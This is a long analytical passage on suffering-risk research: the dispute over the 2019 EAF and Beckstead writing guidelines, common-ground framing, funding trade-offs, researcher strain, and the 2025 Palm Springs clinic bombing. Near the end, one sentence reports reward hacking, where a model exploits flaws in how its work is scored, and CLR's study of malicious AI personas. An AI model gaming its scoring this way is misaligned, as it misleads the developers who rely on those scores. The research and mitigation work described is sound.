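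Carl Shulman, who had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, challenged the comparison in the September forum thread. His comments appear on the forum page *All of Simon_Knutsson's Comments + Replies*. Shulman is not a utilitarian, and he thinks that even convinced utilitarians should commit in advance to not harming people with other values, because cooperation works better than conflict. If a ruler might still commit such an atrocity, everyone else has reason to keep them out of power. Shulman thought this applied "even more strongly" to negative utilitarians, who see no intrinsic good in anybody's life, even if that person values it. Knutsson asked whether a dictator who had made no such commitment would have any reason to make one when killing everyone became possible.

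Shulman has a good point about how much other people have to fear, since most people would probably prefer a world of happy successors to an empty one. But this doesn't show that classical utilitarianism is more plausible. Some commenters in the thread were willing to accept replacement, so critics didn't just invent the classical version of the problem.

### Whether the guidelines were even-handed

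If both theories can recommend killing everyone, then norms meant to prevent such killings should apply to writers on both sides, and to some extent they did. Beckstead warned that naive consequentialism can lead to direct harm, and asked extinction-focused writers to mention ideas that counter extremism. One was the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, harmful actions happen too often because the person who most overrates the action decides whether it happens. But he did not ask these writers to avoid drawing attention to replacement, or to acknowledge that classical utilitarianism can also imply killing everyone.

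EAF was stricter with its own side. In the version that circulated in September, Vollmer and colleagues link to Knutsson's paper in their passage on risky content, apparently as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world. Critics of negative utilitarianism had already been doing that for sixty years. Ord, who also endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, wrote in 2013 that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". If the topic is dangerous, attacking negative utilitarianism may well be more dangerous than defending it, because a reader who sees only this accusation learns none of Knutsson's reasons why killing everyone might increase suffering.

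A practical argument for treating the two sides differently is that a person who wants an empty world can attempt violence today, however hopelessly, while a person who wants to replace humanity has to wait for technology that nobody has. The guidelines were mainly about what a reader might do now. This difference would justify some extra care from pessimists if pessimism does make people more likely to turn violent.

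The public argument over fairness began shortly before EAF released the documents in December. One forum reader had thought that EAF made a fairly one-sided compromise in return for grants, and was pleasantly surprised by Beckstead's guidelines. On reflection, the reader found the exchange "a bit asymmetric", because extinction-focused writers only had to mention a problem they should care about anyway, while suffering-focused writers were expected to present arguments against their own values. The reader asked whether the guidelines mentioned negative utilitarianism or other suffering-focused theories by name. They do not, although they link to an essay on suffering-focused ethics and recommend further reading.

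EAF replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and attention to arguments that matter to other people, while asking writers to represent their own views honestly. It also thought balanced arguments would persuade more people in the effective altruism movement, though it was less sure about people outside it. Its recent workshops and requests for comments on drafts had drawn much more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics. Most feedback on the guidelines had been positive, and EAF promised to ask for more when it reviewed them.

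The reader conceded that the arrangement might be fair, and asked whether someone could publicly argue against working on extinction risks or in favour of voluntary human extinction. EAF answered that the first seemed fine, but the second might inspire riskier content, depending a lot on framing and context. So even a writer who opposed all violence could breach the guidelines.

The reader also wondered whether it would be better to have two organisations, one working on s-risks with an emphasis on moral uncertainty and the other promoting suffering-focused ethics. The founding of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020 created roughly this division, though nothing shows that the dispute caused it.

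### How well the objections hold up

Knutsson's complaint about academic freedom is strongest where EAF approached university researchers. Besides asking about the title of Knutsson's paper, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was giving a seminar called "Pessimism about the Future". The professor planned to argue that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good overall. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said. He wouldn't object to a warning about how extremists might read the argument, but he fears such contacts could be used to silence people or change their conclusions.

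EAF's defenders can point out that it had no power over the professor and that colleagues often suggest new titles. Knutsson agrees that anyone may suggest improvements to a paper, but he objects to this suggestion because of the guidelines and the money behind it. The professor declined, and his paper appeared as he wrote it. There is no documented case of the guidelines stopping a publication.

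That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether fear kept people from writing other papers. In a reply to Ord's essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) notes that expressing negative utilitarian views could harm a person's social life and career. CRS has an obvious interest in the matter, but the concern is plausible in a field with few employers. EAF's employees and grantees also had more to lose than Knutsson.

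Public argument can also make a theory less dangerous. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid the conclusion that people must end all sentient life. The revised theory is based on needs rather than on pleasure and pain. Philosophers can make such revisions only if they're willing to discuss the problem. EAF could answer that specialists can do this work without an alarming title or a popular blog post, but a private draft would have reached fewer of the people who might improve the theory.

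EAF conceded part of the criticism of its secrecy. It wrote in its review of 2019 that it had not sought feedback as systematically as it should have, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full guidelines sooner. It had planned only a general update at the end of the year. Readers will assume that an author who mentions moral uncertainty or cites an opposing philosopher did so because it seemed appropriate. They would want to know if the author was following guidelines that a funder had endorsed, particularly when several philosophers on the suggested reading list had written or endorsed the companion document.

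Private talks between organisations are normal, and people may compromise more easily when they aren't negotiating in public. Knutsson recalls an earlier conversation in which Lukas Gloor of EAF and MacAskill discussed having effective altruists treat suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything, but thinks nobody should make such agreements behind the scenes. A private conversation seems harmless, but the case for disclosure is much stronger when it results in instructions for other writers. EAF's decision to publish suggests that the plan never depended on secrecy.

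The concern about funders holds even without proof of a secret condition. Open Philanthropy has observed that prospective grantees can take even casual interest as encouragement to do a lot of work. It requires staff to get approval before they express strong interest, mainly to avoid wasting applicants' time. An organisation that hopes for a grant as large as its annual budget has a strong reason to notice what a programme officer would like to read. In this case, the same person wrote one set of guidelines and investigated the grant.

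Funders are entitled to support work they think is useful and decline work they think is harmful. Open Philanthropy was also fairly candid on its grant page about wanting more emphasis on shared objectives. EAF had its own reasons to change course. It had spent years trying to improve relations with people who focus on extinction, and their feedback had already led it to do less public moral advocacy. Still, when one funder is so important to a small field, its preferences can narrow what people write even if it never asks for anything. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy could have cleared up much of the suspicion by telling Knutsson whether the grant had depended on EAF not publicly endorsing pessimism about the future.

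## The case for framing the work around shared aims

The dispute over the 2019 guidelines was about what pessimists should say in public. Some s-risk researchers try to make that question less important by building their work around aims that optimists and pessimists already share, such as preventing major wars. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) makes the case for this approach. People can join the work without believing that the future will be bad, so researchers have less need to promote or hide that belief.

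### Why s-risk work divides people

Outsiders tend to associate s-risks with one moral outlook, with some reason. Ajantaival accepts that many people who prioritize s-risks think nothing could make up for at least some future suffering. This is a minority view, but academic philosophers take it seriously. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) showed that several principles that each seem plausible together lead to a similar conclusion, that some depth of suffering outweighs any amount of well-being when we compare populations.

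The disagreement can be deep. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes once being a classical utilitarian who thought that failing to create a vast, happy population was in some ways as bad as genocide. Vinding now sees nothing tragic in the absence of sentient life, since people who never exist don't suffer or lose anything. Someone who still holds the earlier view could easily take this for indifference to an immense loss.

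People also disagree about the label. The title of a 2024 video by Rational Animations calls s-risks "fates worse than extinction". But the standard definition also covers mostly happy futures, and an optimist might object to calling such futures disasters. Knutsson thinks the word "disaster" fits, but he objects to how optimists use the word "risk". They often count the loss of a vast and happy future among the great risks, and he denies that this is a risk at all. He thinks it would be unreasonable to call it a disaster if a lifeless planet stayed lifeless, since such a planet contains nothing bad.

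### Buying more tickets or improving them

The most serious practical conflict is over human extinction. Rational Animations illustrated it with a lottery whose possible outcomes include wonderful futures and terrible ones, an image that Ajantaival traces to Althaus and Gloor's 2016 paper on astronomical suffering. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks improves the tickets humanity already holds. Whether more tickets are worth having depends on how common the terrible outcomes are and how much weight a person gives them.

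Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of survival. If it survives, there is a 90 per cent chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and a 10 per cent chance of the reverse. Extinction counts as zero. Survival then has an expected value of 90 − 10 = 80 for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and 90 − 100 = −10 for someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily.

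One project would raise the chance of survival to 80 per cent. Another would halve the chance that a surviving civilisation ends up in the terrible future. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Choice | Equal weights | Suffering counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 48 | −6 |
| Prevent extinction | 64 | −8 |
| Reduce s-risks | 54 | 27 |
| Do both | 72 | 36 |

The two people disagree about whether preventing extinction is good, but both gain from reducing s-risks. They can still disagree about how much to spend on reducing s-risks, because the person with equal weights would rather fund extinction prevention if only one project can go ahead.

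The last row is more encouraging because survival has positive value for both of them once the s-risk project has succeeded, so the person who used to oppose extinction work now has reason to support it. A strict negative utilitarian, who looks only at expected suffering, wouldn't gain this reason. Expected suffering starts at 6 units, rises to 8 if humanity only prevents extinction, and falls to 3 if it only reduces s-risks. But doing both gives 4, which even a strict negative utilitarian should prefer to doing nothing.

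Ajantaival's claim of common ground applies to measures that reduce s-risks without making extinction more likely. The agreement would not hold without that condition, because in the example, lowering the chance of survival would also reduce expected suffering.

Real projects usually have more mixed effects than the ones in the table. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, could improve humanity's long-term future as well as make survival more likely, because the survivors of such a war might still settle space, but with worse values. Anyone who opposes all work to prevent extinction on suffering-focused grounds has to show that the extra chance of survival matters more than effects like these, which is very hard.

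### Trading instead of cancelling out

Doing both projects is a simple case of moral trade. People who care most about survival could pay for some work on s-risks, and people who care most about suffering could support work against extinction in return. If the two projects in the example cost the same, both groups would do better than if neither went ahead.

Open conflict can waste everything the two groups spend. Suppose each has $1 million and they lobby on opposite sides of a bill to speed up space settlement. If they are equally persuasive, they spend $2 million without changing the outcome. They could have spent that money on safeguards against cruel uses of AI, which both want. The Center for Reducing Suffering sees a similar danger in its own advocacy. It cites Tomasik's argument that promoting suffering-focused ethics may be an especially robust strategy, but also his worry about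 zero-sum dynamics, in which one side can gain only what another loses.

Partly for this reason, Baumann (2021) wrote an overview of priorities that excluded measures that seemed likely to backfire by causing great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. Baumann then wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst* mainly for effective altruists who already cared about the long-term future. It includes a chapter on better politics, as well as chapters on moral advocacy and emerging technologies.

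The lobbying example assumes two equally strong groups, which is unrealistic here. A field of a few dozen people would probably lose a public fight with the much larger community that works on extinction. This gives s-risk researchers a strong reason to compromise, but the larger community has less reason to. It may still want to trade because it shares some of the concern or values a reputation for treating minorities fairly.

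### Shared risk factors and positive goals

Much of the proposed common ground consists of risk factors, conditions that make many bad outcomes more likely. Baumann compares them to poor diet and lack of exercise. A doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get, and a government can try to prevent escalating conflicts without knowing which s-risk would have followed. Ajantaival also lists fanaticism, vengeful or sadistic leaders, narrow moral concern, and incentives to ignore harm. Most of these plausibly also worsen suffering today or raise the risk of extinction.

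Baumann expects risk factors to make one another worse. Polarisation could help a cruel person gain power, that ruler could block efforts to prevent s-risks, and advanced technology could multiply the resulting harm. If this is right, it makes sense to keep every factor fairly low, because the worst outcomes would come from several of them at once. Vinding calls a similar strategy the bounding approach, in which society tries to stay well away from dangerous conditions even though nobody knows exactly where they begin. The approach is sensible under uncertainty, but no one has been able to measure how the factors interact to produce an s-risk.

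Ajantaival would go further and turn the risk factors into positive goals. Instead of fighting fanaticism, for example, people could build institutions that help rivals compromise. Such goals are proxies that are easier to pursue or measure and should tend to reduce s-risks.

The argument for proxies is partly psychological. Reducing s-risks is an abstract task that never ends, and a person who succeeds may see no evidence of it. People find it easier to stay motivated by a concrete goal they can complete, and easier to cooperate on one that others already want. A proxy can also let them check their progress, but they may start to pursue the measure for its own sake. A group that counted signed peace agreements could report steady success while the agreements failed to prevent any wars. Ajantaival warns against such over-optimisation and recommends revising proxies as people learn more.

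### Knutsson's limits on acceptable trade-offs

Knutsson arrives at similar practical advice without adding up happiness and suffering. His 2025 article draws on the ethics of risk, the branch of philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to danger. Imposing a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, the person at risk hasn't consented, and somebody else stands to benefit. It is especially hard to justify for the sake of what he calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

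He gives the example of driving a badly injured person to hospital. It seems right to drive a little less cautiously than usual if this gives the passenger a good chance of avoiding chronic pain, even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to impose the same danger just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson thinks that large-scale space settlement for the sake of future happiness would resemble the pleasure trip. Future people can't consent to the risk. Those who suffered if things went badly would probably also have borne that risk for other people's benefit, because a future that went well would have contained different individuals.

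Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. In the lottery example, doing both projects would meet this condition, but preventing extinction alone would not. He would still treat ten billion involuntary deaths as far worse than ten million, but would not count the end of the species as a further moral loss.

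The weak point in this argument is the idea of a pure benefit. A classical utilitarian will deny that creating a joyful life matters so much less than relieving pain, and may ask why preventing that life requires no consent. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists. He says his analysis doesn't depend on this doubt, but it does depend on the more common intuition that rescuing people from misery can justify risks that adding to their pleasure cannot. Readers who reject that intuition have much less reason to accept his limit.

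One of his practical suggestions could appeal to almost everybody. He proposes helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that relieve their suffering and strengthen their ability to defend themselves. This would help people now and might discourage later wars, including ones that could lead to s-risks or extinction. He is right to be tentative about the idea, since strengthening one side could also prolong a war.

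### How ordinary people weigh suffering

If most people cared more about suffering than about happiness, s-risk researchers would have less need to soften their message. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Althaus, who helped write the 2019 guidelines, was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

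In one experiment, 474 Americans judged an imaginary world of 1,000 people. Some participants read that part of the population always felt the way people do when falling in love, while the rest felt something like torture. Others read that everyone spent some of their time in each state. On average, participants thought that about 75 per cent of the people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world.

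Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers told 278 other participants that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally strong. The average answer then fell to about 61 per cent, which still gave suffering more weight. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what a classical utilitarian might say, and 37 per cent of participants required no more than 51 per cent happiness.

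The extra weight disappeared when people judged whether to create somebody new. In two further experiments, with 157 and 369 participants, people thought adding an extremely happy person to the world was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad. This counts against the Asymmetry, on which creating a happy person is at best neutral. Spears (2019) found something similar in *The Asymmetry of population ethics* by asking people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought the child's likely happiness and likely suffering were both morally relevant, and only 15 per cent thought suffering alone was.

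The most helpful result for s-risk researchers comes from a study by Caviola and colleagues, in which 789 people compared small and large civilisations. Participants preferred one billion unhappy people to ten billion, with an average rating of 2.32 on a scale where 4 meant no preference and lower numbers favoured the smaller population. They also slightly preferred the smaller population when the people were happy (3.71), although they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though they had been told to assume that overpopulation would cause no problems.

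In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Vinding infers that the public would rather prevent a huge miserable population than create a huge happy one. Vinding also cites a Future of Life Institute survey in which roughly a third of 14,866 respondents chose minimising suffering as the best aim for a future civilisation, more than any other aim. In a pilot study by Caviola's team with 172 participants, people required, on average, about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

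The jump from about three to one in the first experiment to a hundred to one in the pilot suggests that wording matters a great deal. Stijn Bruers assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research. He had only weak confidence in the finding about adding new people and expected answers to change with the options offered. Participants could also be inconsistent. In other experiments, they thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, though their preference for better total welfare grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

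Critics also doubt that such intuitions deserve much trust. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* addresses the argument that evolution has biased people towards the negative, because an animal loses more offspring through a fatal injury than it gains from one successful mating. Such a bias would matter for deciding which moral view is correct, but it matters less to a campaigner who wants to know what the public will support.

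The surveys support a modest version of the common-ground argument. Many Americans seem to give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, so a plea to avoid terrible futures should make sense to them. But there is little sign that they would accept stricter suffering-focused views, and the experiments on adding people suggest that most would reject the claim that new happy lives have no value.

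### What a softer framing can lose

Critics can fairly object that talk of shared aims hides the disagreement or leaves out the most distinctive work. Ajantaival's two lists of goals illustrate the problem. The list for people focused on s-risks includes greater concern for suffering, and AI systems designed to avoid the worst outcomes even when conflicts escalate. The nearest equivalents in the common-ground list are "optimally inclusive moral concern" and cooperative norms around emerging technologies. A government could adopt both and never fund research on AI systems that fail safely.

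Many people already pursue the broad goals, so a handful of s-risk researchers may add little by joining them. Their advantage is that they look for dangers others overlook, such as an AI system carrying out threats against digital minds. If they stop discussing these dangers to seem agreeable, perhaps nobody else will work on them.

Ajantaival argues that people should neither overstate nor understate how far their aims agree. Researchers can use the concept of s-risks for analysis and shared goals for much of the practical work. Specialists can still pursue narrow problems, and the common-ground list is openly presented as a translation of a more specific one. This answers the charge of concealment as long as organisations publish both versions, but a funder who reads only the softer version could still be misled about what a charity most wants.

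Moral trade gives researchers a further reason to be open about their differences. People can't offer a fair exchange if they hide what they want, and a partner who discovers the real goal later may feel cheated and abandon the bargain. Knutsson's article shows that researchers can be candid and still compromise. He says openly that he doubts positive value exists, and still recommends preventing major wars, which readers can support for their own reasons.

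## The case for putting present suffering first

People who agree that s-risks would be terrible can still think that present suffering should come first. A child who has malaria today certainly exists, whereas the digital minds in many s-risk scenarios may never exist, or may be unable to suffer. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count infections and drop what doesn't work, but s-risk researchers may never find out whether they changed anything. Money and skilled people are also limited, and whatever goes to speculative research can't be used to help people who are in pain now.

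This argument should trouble suffering-focused readers most. Jesse Clifton, who used to run the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), has since moved towards work on animal welfare. In *Facing Up to the Worst*, the Center for Reducing Suffering invites people to join its fellowship and accepts that they could come to see s-risks as "a distraction from the urgency of alleviating ongoing suffering".

Critics often make three claims about s-risk research without separating them: that it uses up money and talent, that it draws public attention away from current harms, and that it leads people to care less about present victims. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

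### Money and talent

CLR spent £2.36 million (roughly $3 million) in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Center on Long-Term Risk*. Adding the Center for Reducing Suffering's usual budget of $125,000 gives about $3.1 million a year for the two main s-risk charities.

Advocates for farmed animals spend about 84 times as much as the two s-risk charities. In the Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024*, 211 organisations reported spending a combined $259.6 million a year, including more than $21 million on building networks. Health aid to developing countries is far larger. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) quotes a preliminary estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that tracks such spending. At that rate, donors spend the equivalent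 of both s-risk charities' combined yearly budget in about 42 minutes.

Even a tiny share of global aid can be a real loss to the people it could have helped. If a health programme could save a life for $5,000, the $3.1 million would save 620 people a year.

How many lives the money would actually have saved depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Some of CLR's funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would probably have spent it on other long-term risks. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and farmed animal welfare, so its grants are more likely to divert money from present victims. If one dollar in ten would have gone to the health programme, the figure falls to 62 lives. Much the same is true of talent, since CLR's AI researchers would probably have worked elsewhere in AI if they had not joined.

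S-risk work takes resources, but too few to make much difference to the larger causes, which political decisions affect far more. According to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), Britain alone cut its health aid by $891 million in 2026. That is nearly 290 times what the two s-risk charities spend.

### Public attention

The debate about attention is mostly about AI and human extinction. Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and other AI researchers argue that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this argument and describes several ways the diversion might happen. Warnings about extinction might attract investment by making AI look powerful, give technology executives more say over policy, or lead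 politicians to legislate for future systems and neglect current ones.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first of these effects. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that extra money could support work on both present and future harms. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so they have a stake in the debate.

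Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

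As intended, the alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

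| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

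This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about job losses or biased software. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could rate both kinds of danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. For this reason, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

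The findings apply only partly to s-risks, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A story about tortured digital minds might hold readers' attention better than one about extinction, or seem so strange that they ignore it. The present victims would also be different, since s-risk charities compete for concern more with caged hens and people in poverty than with victims of biased software. A closer test would have people read about s-risks, then check whether they were less willing to sign a petition against factory farming.

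There is some reason to think concern about s-risks takes little attention away from present suffering. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that nearby harms such as unemployment concern the public more than extinction does. If remote dangers hold so little attention, they probably don't draw much away from other problems. Few people have heard of s-risks in any case.

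### Concern for present victims

The charge about values would matter even if s-risk work used no resources. Critics fear that people who think in astronomical numbers will come to see present victims as too few to matter. If a possible future contains 10^25 beings as miserable as factory-farmed animals, lowering the chance of that future by one in a hundred trillion would spare 100 billion beings in expectation. That is more than the roughly 70 billion land animals the meat industry kills in a year. Anyone who takes this calculation literally will struggle to justify helping the animals on a single farm.

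Longtermists have sometimes reached conclusions that sound callous. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries have more influence on the future. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has cited this passage as a sign of where longtermist thinking leads.

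Beckstead was comparing indirect effects, and a person can rank one cause below another without caring any less about the people it helps. But those people still lose help if a foundation accepts the ranking and moves its money elsewhere.

Whether s-risk research makes people more callous is a psychological question that texts like these can't settle. In the field's defence, the Center for Reducing Suffering says it aims to prevent the worst suffering both now and in the long-term future, and its writers often discuss factory farming. But these are committed people describing their own values, and someone whose concern had slowly faded might not notice. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments help little, because they measured beliefs after a few headlines, not sympathy after years of work. Researchers could learn more by asking fellowship applicants how they divide their donations, then asking both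 the successful and unsuccessful ones again a year later.

### How s-risk researchers reply

The usual answer to the objection about cost is that an extra dollar does more good in a neglected field. If each doubling of a field's spending did the same amount of good in every field, an extra dollar would do about 84 times as much good in s-risk research as in farmed animal advocacy. But this assumption may well be false. A field can be small because people have overlooked it or because it offers little useful work, and without feedback it is hard to tell which.

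Present causes are also becoming more neglected. Health aid fell by 12 per cent in 2025 and by another 5 per cent in 2026. Think Global Health reports that total health spending per person in low-income countries fell by an average of 3 per cent a year over this period, even though governments there spent more. A clinic that has just lost a donor may be able to use new money immediately.

The appeal to scale is more powerful but depends on numbers that nobody can check. If $1 million has a one in a million chance of preventing the misery of a trillion beings, it spares a million beings in expectation, which is a thousand times better than helping 1,000 people for certain. If the chance is really one in a trillion, it spares one being in expectation, and helping the 1,000 people is far better.

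The Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges the difficulty and asks whether some scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over money by promising an enormous but wildly improbable reward. But it also maintains that people should carefully study how the worst outcomes might happen and what could prevent them before setting s-risks aside. This standard is demanding, because donors can't study every speculative catastrophe before they fund present needs such as mosquito nets.

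S-risk researchers can fairly point out that work on present suffering can also be hard to measure. The farmed animal groups in the Stray Dog Institute's survey put 22 per cent of their spending into research, training and other ways of strengthening their own movement, and this work may take years to help any animals.

Some measures help both now and later, such as reducing shared risk factors like war. CLR's work on inoculation prompting is another example. CLR studies malicious AI personas because it considers them an especially worrying source of s-risks, but Anthropic has since found that inoculation prompting also prevents reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way developers score its work. That is useful for today's AI systems, but it doesn't help malaria patients or hens, and a donor who cares mainly about them should fund programmes that help them directly.

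S-risk research seems defensible at its present size, as a small bet by people who care about suffering. The argument that the field is neglected would not justify moving most farmed-animal funding into it, because with that much money it would no longer be neglected.

### The strain on researchers

The work is also hard on the people who do it. Most people find it easier to help a friend than to help strangers who may never exist. S-risk researchers can work toward their goal only indirectly, and they know their work could backfire.

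*Impact obsession* (Althaus and Tur, 2023) describes what can happen to people in this position, though it is about effective altruists in general. It draws on Althaus and Tur's own experience and that of Tur's therapy clients. People with impact obsession base their self-worth on how much good they do. They compare themselves with the most successful people they know, and raise their standards each time they reach them. Some feel guilty about going dancing when they could be working. In the unhealthy form, fear of being worthless drives the effort, and anxiety can lead to insomnia, poorer work and then more anxiety. Althaus and Tur list depression and burnout among the possible results, and say they have experienced most of the harms they describe to some degree.

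Althaus and Tur's account is slight evidence against the charge of callousness, since many of the people they describe are distressed by how much suffering they see around them. But Althaus and Tur don't try to estimate how common the problem is among s-risk researchers.

The EA Forum discussion *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* compares survey figures from the larger field of AI safety with a study of academics. In AI safety, 29 per cent reported hopelessness or depression, and 45 per cent had considered leaving or cutting back. Among the academics, 26.5 per cent had depressive symptoms and 51 per cent had considered leaving. This might suggest that thinking about catastrophe adds little to the ordinary strain of research. Zsolt Kelly Bene replied that AI safety workers share many of the academics' other problems, such as insecure jobs and short-term funding, so the comparison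 can't isolate the effect of the subject. A survey of s-risk researchers alone would be hard to keep anonymous because the field has only a few dozen people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Budget 2024* set aside £27,762 for staff health and wellbeing, between 2 and 3 per cent of planned salaries. The budget doesn't show how much staff needed this support or whether it helped.

Althaus and Tur recommend finding other sources of meaning and learning to work from enthusiasm instead of fear. They also suggest self-compassion and exposure therapy, in which a person gradually faces what they fear. Others in the field advise treating impact as a shared effort, building skills patiently and accepting what one cannot change. Therapists already use some of these methods for perfectionism, which has much in common with impact obsession, but the evidence for using them with s-risk researchers is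 testimony.

Researchers may find this advice hard to follow in the right spirit. Althaus and Tur count it as a symptom when people value their hobbies mainly as a way to do more good, so a researcher who goes dancing only to work better the next day still has that symptom.

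## Whether pessimism about the future leads to violence

The case for restraint depends on the claim that people who come to expect a bad future are more likely to turn violent. In 2019, Vollmer and colleagues had no real example to cite. In 2025, a man who called himself a negative utilitarian bombed a fertility clinic in California. His attack is the closest thing to a test of the claim so far, although he seems to have had no connection with s-risk research.

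The feared path to violence has three steps: a reader comes to believe that the future is bad, rejects the ordinary moral limits on what one person may do to others, and then acts violently. Writers on s-risks mostly influence the first step, so their restraint prevents violence only if that step makes the later ones more likely. Finding that violent people are often pessimists would not prove this, because despair could cause both the pessimism and the violence.

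### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four people. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". It summarizes this ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that nonexistence is best.

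The Palm Springs bomber left behind a website and a half-hour audio recording. The Intercept's *What is "Efilism," the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes passages in which he says that he is angry that he exists and that he hopes people will begin "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". He chose a fertility clinic because he saw fertility treatment as the epitome of "pro-life ideology", according to the FBI affidavit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) notes that he tried to livestream the attack and that he said its purpose was to get people's attention.

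His ideas came largely from YouTube and message boards. He recommended videos by Gary Mosher, the New Jersey man who invented efilism, and a Reddit group devoted to it. The website also mentioned negative utilitarianism and a form of veganism that opposes all human use of animals, according to ASIS International's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack* (2025). In a passage quoted by The American Spectator, a conservative opinion magazine, he called himself and his best friend "negative utilitarians".

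There is no documented link between the attack and s-risk research. The Justice Department's account and the main news reports don't mention s-risks or the organisations that study them. The journalist Max Read, in *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism*, found no sign that the attacker used LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, or was interested in AI safety or effective altruism. He could still have read an essay on s-risks without anyone reporting it.

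No court tested the official account of the two men's motives. Prosecutors charged a 32-year-old man with helping the attacker obtain materials and said he shared the attacker's views. He died in custody on 24 June, before any trial, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide (Kent Reporter, *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*, 2025).

### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

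The ideas behind the attack are easy to confuse with suffering-focused ethics, because all of them start from the badness of suffering.

| View | Central claim |
|---|---|
| Antinatalism | People should not have children, because life involves suffering and nobody can consent to being born. |
| Promortalism | It is better to die sooner than later. |
| Efilism ("life" spelled backwards) | All sentient life should end, including animal life. |
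| Suffering-focused ethics | Preventing suffering has priority over other aims. |

The South African philosopher David Benatar, the best-known academic antinatalist, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out on it. He concludes that a person who never exists loses nothing, whereas coming into existence always brings some harm. This is an argument against having children, and it does not justify hurting people who already exist. The extremism researcher Brian Levin told reporters that the antinatalist movement the attacker linked to condemns violence.

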